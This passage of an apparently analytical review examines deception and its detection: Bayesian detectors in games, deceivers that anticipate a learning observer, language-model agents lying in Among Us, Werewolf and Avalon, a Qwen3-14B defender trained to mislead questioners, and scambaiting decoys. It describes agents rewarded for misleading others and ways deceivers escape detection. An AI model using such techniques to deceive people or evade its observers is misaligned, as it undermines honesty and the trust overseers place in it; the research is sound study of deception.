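The detector also triggers wrongly against honest senders. When a sender's offers really were random, it did so in nearly every game at the strictest settings and in slightly under half of games at the loosest. These false alarms are hard to avoid because a single round of earnings outside the accepted range permanently rules out the random type. Even at the loosest setting, that range runs only from the 10th to the 90th percentile of what the receiver expects, so a random sender has about a one in five chance of falling outside it each round.

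Even with loose settings, the receiver's average earnings from random senders fell from an expected 0.5 per round to about 0.4. That loss is about as large as the best gain against a deceiver, so the base-rate problem arises again. If one group of settings produces both results, the detector's gains offset its losses only when deceivers are at least as common as random senders, unless it also deters some senders from deceiving.

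Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a graded measure of how well each type fits the observed behaviour, which would allow a milder response to weak signs of trouble. A fallback of rejecting every offer for ever deters deceivers because it is so destructive, but that also makes it harmful when triggered by mistake. A guard could use a gentler fallback, such as making any party whose behaviour fits no known type wait at a distance, and could then tolerate more false alarms.

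In a second, zero-sum game, the detector protected a player who was itself a deceiver. This player, the bluffer, knew which of two payoff tables was in use and misled its opponent by playing at first as if the other table were in use. A more sophisticated opponent saw through the bluff. Without the detector, the bluffer attributed this opponent's odd choices to chance and lost 2 points per round. With the detector, the bluffer noticed that its opponent wasn't behaving like any it knew and switched to the strategy with the best worst case, which in this game is honest play. The opponent adjusted, and both then scored zero.

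This works well because a zero-sum game has a clear safe strategy to fall back on. The players also learned their scores only at the end, so the bluffer had to rely entirely on the check for typical behaviour.

Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently well-disguised opponent could escape their detector, and that erratic behaviour by honest parties would make deception harder to spot. They also note that the detector only observes and can't probe the other player to find out whether odd behaviour was a mistake or part of a plan.

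### When both sides keep learning

An observer who meets the same opponent many times can also update its models between encounters. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how long deception keeps working against such an observer. An agent made 400 trips across a grid to one of five possible destinations, trying to hide which one. On each trip, a neural network saw about the first half of the route and guessed the destination. It was then given the full route and the correct destination, and updated itself. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with several kinds of deceiver.

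Deceivers with a fixed method did well at first, but the observer soon learned to recognise their routes. A deceiver that adjusted its route after every trip also became less effective, because it was always responding to what the observer had already learned. The most successful deceiver learned how the observer tended to change and prepared for the observer's next adjustment. It kept the observer's belief in the true destination lowest throughout the 400 trips, though its routes were slightly longer.

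In a further test, pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent. As the observer gained experience, the pirates had more success against every deceiver, though the improvement was much slower against the best one, which anticipated the observer's learning.

Real encounters would be harder for both sides. The observer learned the true destination after each trip, whereas a guard who lets someone through may never find out whether they were hostile. The deceiver saw the observer's guess after every trip, which few attackers could do. Cao and colleagues' observer was a recurrent network that had at first seen only examples of honest travel. It had no explicit model of a deceiver, no way to choose its own probes and no check for behaviour that fitted none of its expectations. An observer with those defences might have caught up sooner.

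## Language-model agents as deceivers and detectors

The guard at the checkpoint knows how often travellers walk through a flare. When the probe is a question and the reaction is a sentence, nobody can tabulate such frequencies, because there are countless possible answers and most never occur twice. Researchers who work with language models get the observer's belief in two main ways. They ask the observing model how likely each party is to be hostile, or they have a separate program compute the probability from what has happened so far. A third way is to read the deceiver's internal activations, as the AgentDecept classifier did.

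Many of these studies use hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The researchers know every player's role, so they can check whether the players' beliefs about each other's roles are correct.

### A reward for misleading others

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) studied agents that could only move and shoot, and learned by trial and error in simulation. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, a red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green lumberjack harvests trees. Blue and green players can't see which team anyone else is on.

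The researchers gave some red agents a bonus of −ln ρ for each action, where

ρ = P(action | true role) / P(action).

The denominator averages over all the roles the observer considers possible. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief in the agent's true role, so the bonus is positive when that belief falls. At the checkpoint, with a 10% prior and an undisguised attacker, obeying a flare lowers the guard's belief to 1.2% and would give the attacker a bonus of 2.1. Defying it raises the belief to 50% and would give the attacker a penalty of 1.6.

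To calculate the bonus, the agent must estimate what the other players have seen and how they would interpret its action. Shooting towards the general gives red away only to a blue player who thinks red knows the general is there.

Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. According to Aitchison and colleagues, a blue player using only the team sizes would have scored 0.659, so watching a deceptive red player may have made blue's estimates worse. But the two averages each come from only four training runs, and their margins of error overlap.

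Red gained only a little by misleading blue. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a certain loss and 10 a certain win. Red agents without the bonus never learned to deceive. The green player learned to deceive without any bonus, perhaps because red was posing as green, and blue had become hostile to both.

### Asking the players what they believe

Researchers can ask language models directly for their beliefs. Mirakhor (2026) did this in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, using 8,718 games of Among Us played by 21 models from seven families, with no human players. Crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors try to kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if the crew no longer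 outnumbers them or if they survive until time runs out.

At each meeting, every living player stated the probability that each of the others was an impostor, once before anyone spoke and again just before the vote. With the 11 open models, Mirakhor also asked whether a given player was the impostor and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. An impostor might distort its stated probabilities to keep its cover, so the second method may better reflect what the model has inferred.

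The detection score is 1 minus the average squared gap between a crewmate's probabilities and the truth. The deception score is how much crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls over a meeting. The table gives averages for games in which one model played every role.

| Players | Impostors | Crew wins | Detection score | Score for a flat guess | Change in suspicion of an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
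| 5 | 1 | 94% | 0.87 | 0.82 | +9 points |
| 6 | 1 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.84 | +11 points |
| 6 | 2 | 46% | 0.75 | 0.77 | +6 points |
| 7 | 2 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.78 | +5 points |

With two impostors, the models' beliefs were on average no better than a flat guess, although Mirakhor describes detection as solved. A flat guess gives every player the same probability of being an impostor, equal to the share of impostors among the players judged. Its score here is estimated from the shares for the open models, which ranged from 20% to 37%.

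### Are the stated beliefs reliable?

A player's beliefs are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the players it gives a 70% probability of being an impostor are impostors. When different models played the two sides, stated probabilities were off by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model. This doesn't show that the models detected much, because a player that always gave the average share of impostors as its probability would also be well calibrated.

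When one model played both sides, the average error was between 2 and 18 points for stated probabilities and between 20 and 42 points for the yes-or-no question. Mirakhor attributes this to smaller samples, but that can't be the whole explanation. Each model answered the yes-or-no question more than 5,000 times, too many for chance to produce errors of 20 points or more. An observer who relies on a model's stated belief should therefore check its calibration in the setting where the model will be used.

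### Why win rates missed deception

In games between different models, those that won more often as crew also had better detection scores, with a correlation of 0.81. For impostors, the correlation between winning and the deception score was only 0.22, with a margin of error that included zero. Winning as an impostor correlated more strongly (0.47) with a score that combines kills and survival, which is unsurprising because impostors win by killing and surviving. Two other rating systems gave similar results.

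An impostor can win by killing quickly and staying out of sight, without changing anyone's mind. The number of impostors also greatly affects the result, as the table shows. A ranking by wins is therefore weak evidence of which models lie well.

With every model, crewmates were on average more suspicious of an impostor after a meeting than before it. Mirakhor concludes that, at least by this measure, impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone. But suspicion also rises because of what other players report. Suppose crewmates are 30% sure that a player is an impostor before a meeting and 40% sure after the player lies, and that a confession would have made them certain. The lie counts as a failure on the deception score, but by Sobel's definition it deceived them, because the truth would have left them with more accurate beliefs.

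The game software also helped both sides. It gave each impostor an alibi and a choice of three prepared lies, and made players rephrase statements that gave them away. It compared claims about players' whereabouts with its own records and could warn listeners of a lie. Few observers outside a game have that kind of help, so impostors might deceive more successfully without it.

Measuring beliefs before and after a single message can help separate the speaker's influence from everyone else's. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) applies this method to 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from 200 Werewolf games played by language models.

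### Detection and false accusation rates

*WOLF* (2025) gives the counts needed to calculate detection and false accusation rates. In 100 games of Werewolf, again between models, players judged whether others' statements were deceptive. The researchers compared these judgements with the speakers' own reports of whether they had been deceptive.

| Role of the player judging | Deceptive statements flagged | Honest statements flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
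|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 61% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Seer | 51% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Doctor | 57% | 51% | 1.1 |
| Werewolf | 58% | 51% | 1.1 |
| All | 57% | 44% | 1.3 |

These rates follow from the paper's counts. Its printed overall detection rate of 48% doesn't match them.

A likelihood ratio of 1.3 is very weak evidence. It would raise a 10% belief that a statement is deceptive to only about 13%. The paper describes the players as cautious judges whose accusations are usually right, and 77% of their flags were correct. But 72% of the statements they judged were deceptive, so flagging at random would have been right 72% of the time. When lies are common, even a poor detector's alarms are mostly correct, which is the reverse of the usual base-rate problem.

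The comparison also depends on the speakers reporting their intentions accurately. If a model misreported its intentions, the researchers would have counted a correct judgement as a mistake.

### Leaving the belief to another program

If language models are poor at tracking who is probably lying, a separate program can do it for them. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built an agent for Avalon, another hidden-role game, in which a language model handles the conversation and a probabilistic model infers the other players' roles. Without the probabilistic model, the largest language models they tested played well but needed a great deal of computation, and smaller versions that could respond in real time did much worse.

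The combined agent won 67% of its games against people in a controlled study. This is the only result in this section from games with human players, and it shows that separating inference from conversation can work against them. But a win rate doesn't give the agent's detection or false accusation rate. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) adds that win rates vary a lot by chance, so they are a noisy measure even of overall play.

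### Questions whose answers the observer knows

The airport trial suggested that checkable questions expose liars. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can lie to an observer that asks such questions. One model, the attacker, tries to find out where someone works, for example the division, department and team. Another, the defender, knows the answer and tries to make the attacker believe a false one. The attacker is the observer, because it has to judge whether the defender is honest.

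Both sides know which divisions, departments and teams exist. In about two-thirds of the conversations, the attacker also knows part of the answer, but the defender isn't told which part. The attacker starts with a trust score of 5. It can raise the score when the defender correctly answers a question whose answer the attacker already knows, and it lowers the score after a contradiction or an evasion. If the score reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender fails. The defender succeeds only if the attacker leaves satisfied with a wrong answer and has learned no new true information.

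| Defender | Success when the attacker knows part of the answer | Success overall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to mislead | 4% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to work out the attacker's beliefs and mislead it | 13% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, same instructions | 27% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same instructions | 34% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 42% | 51% |

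The second row shows how effective known-answer questions are. The overall figure implies that the defender told simply to mislead fooled nearly every attacker that knew nothing, but only one in 25 of those that knew part of the answer. A liar who doesn't know which facts the observer knows is likely to contradict them.

Xiao and colleagues rewarded the defender for fooling the attacker and for correctly estimating the attacker's prior knowledge. It learned to ask its own questions to find out what the attacker already knew. Rewarding only the estimate was almost as effective, raising success against partly informed attackers from 13% to 41%. However, the defender trained with both rewards succeeded only about two-thirds of the time against attackers that knew nothing, less often than the plain liar.

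In another test, the researchers told an untrained Qwen3-14B defender exactly what the attacker knew, and its success against partly informed attackers rose from 17% to 59%. Known-answer questions therefore work much better when the other side can't tell which questions are tests.

The observer, here the attacker, can also bluff by pretending to know more than it does. When partly informed attackers bluffed, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate against them fell from 34% to 21%, and the fully trained defender's fell from 42% to 34%. Bluffing doesn't help against every defender, however. One trained only to fool attackers did better against bluffers than against ordinary attackers (46% compared with 34%). A list of possible answers also helps the attacker. In an early version of the task without one, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker every time because the attacker couldn't check an invented answer.

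All these conversations were between models, and none included an honest defender, so they don't show how often the attacker would wrongly judge a truthful defender to be deceptive. The defender assumes that everyone who asks is hostile. Xiao and colleagues suggest activating it only after a separate filter has flagged a user. If the filter flagged an honest user by mistake, the system would give that user false information.

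### Scammers who screen for decoys

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who may be talking to a decoy. Some defenders run software that poses as a scam victim and keeps the scammer talking until he names the bank account that should receive the money, which banks can then shut down. The scammer is the observer, like the guard, and must decide whether the other party is a real victim or a decoy, which is the hostile type.

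The model reduces each exchange to one of three signals: green if the other party looks like a victim, yellow if the exchange is ambiguous and red if it is suspicious. The scammer starts from the true share of decoys in the population, which the table assumes is 30%, and updates by Bayes' rule.

| Signal | Probability from a victim | Probability from a decoy | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a decoy afterwards | With α = 2 |
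|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 11% | 3% |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 46% | 63% |
| Red | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 72% | 94% |

The last column uses α, a parameter for how sharply the scammer reacts to evidence. The model raises each probability to the power α before applying Bayes' rule, which raises the likelihood ratio to the same power. An α of 1 gives the ordinary rule. With an α of 2, the scammer updates as if it had seen each signal twice. This makes its screening more decisive but not better informed, since the signals are the same.

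Two other parameters, γ and β, change the signals. As γ rises from 0 to 1, victims and decoys become easier to tell apart, and at 1 a single signal identifies either. As β rises, decoys imitate victims more closely, much as the checkpoint attacker did with a higher q.

### When decoys become common

Satyam and colleagues computed strategies for both sides and simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting.

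| Share of decoys | Conversations the scammer abandons | Decoys that obtain an account | Accounts obtained per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 1% | 39% | about 20 |
| 30% | 15% | 23% | about 69 |
| 80% | 78% | 3.5% | about 28 |

More decoys make scammers more suspicious, so each decoy obtains fewer accounts. The total obtained peaks at about 81 per 1,000 contacts, when around 45% of contacts are decoys. Scamming stops being profitable when the share reaches between 55% and 60%. Defenders who want to collect accounts should therefore deploy fewer decoys than those who want to put scammers out of business. Over most of the range of decoy shares, a scammer who reaches a real victim still gets paid about half the time, so the losses come mainly from meeting fewer victims.

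A decoy that asks for account details also risks giving itself away. When the scammer is poor at reading signals (γ = 0), decoys that press for details obtain an account in 23% of conversations, compared with 10% for those that wait. At γ = 0.25, the two approaches succeed about equally often (9.7% and 9.4%).

The paper concludes that decoys gain when both sides improve at the same pace. But it pairs a γ of 0.25 with a β of 0.5, and a γ of 0.5 with a β of 0.75, and calls these steps equal. Imitation is ahead of detection in both pairs, so the comparison favours the decoys from the start.

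These results come from simulation alone. Records of more than 2,600 real exchanges between scammers and decoys informed the model's structure and some of its costs, but the signal probabilities are assumptions. The break-even point also depends on the assumed payoffs, including a gain of 100 for a scammer who gets paid and a loss of 5 for each turn spent on a decoy. A scammer who lost less per turn could break even with a larger share of decoys.
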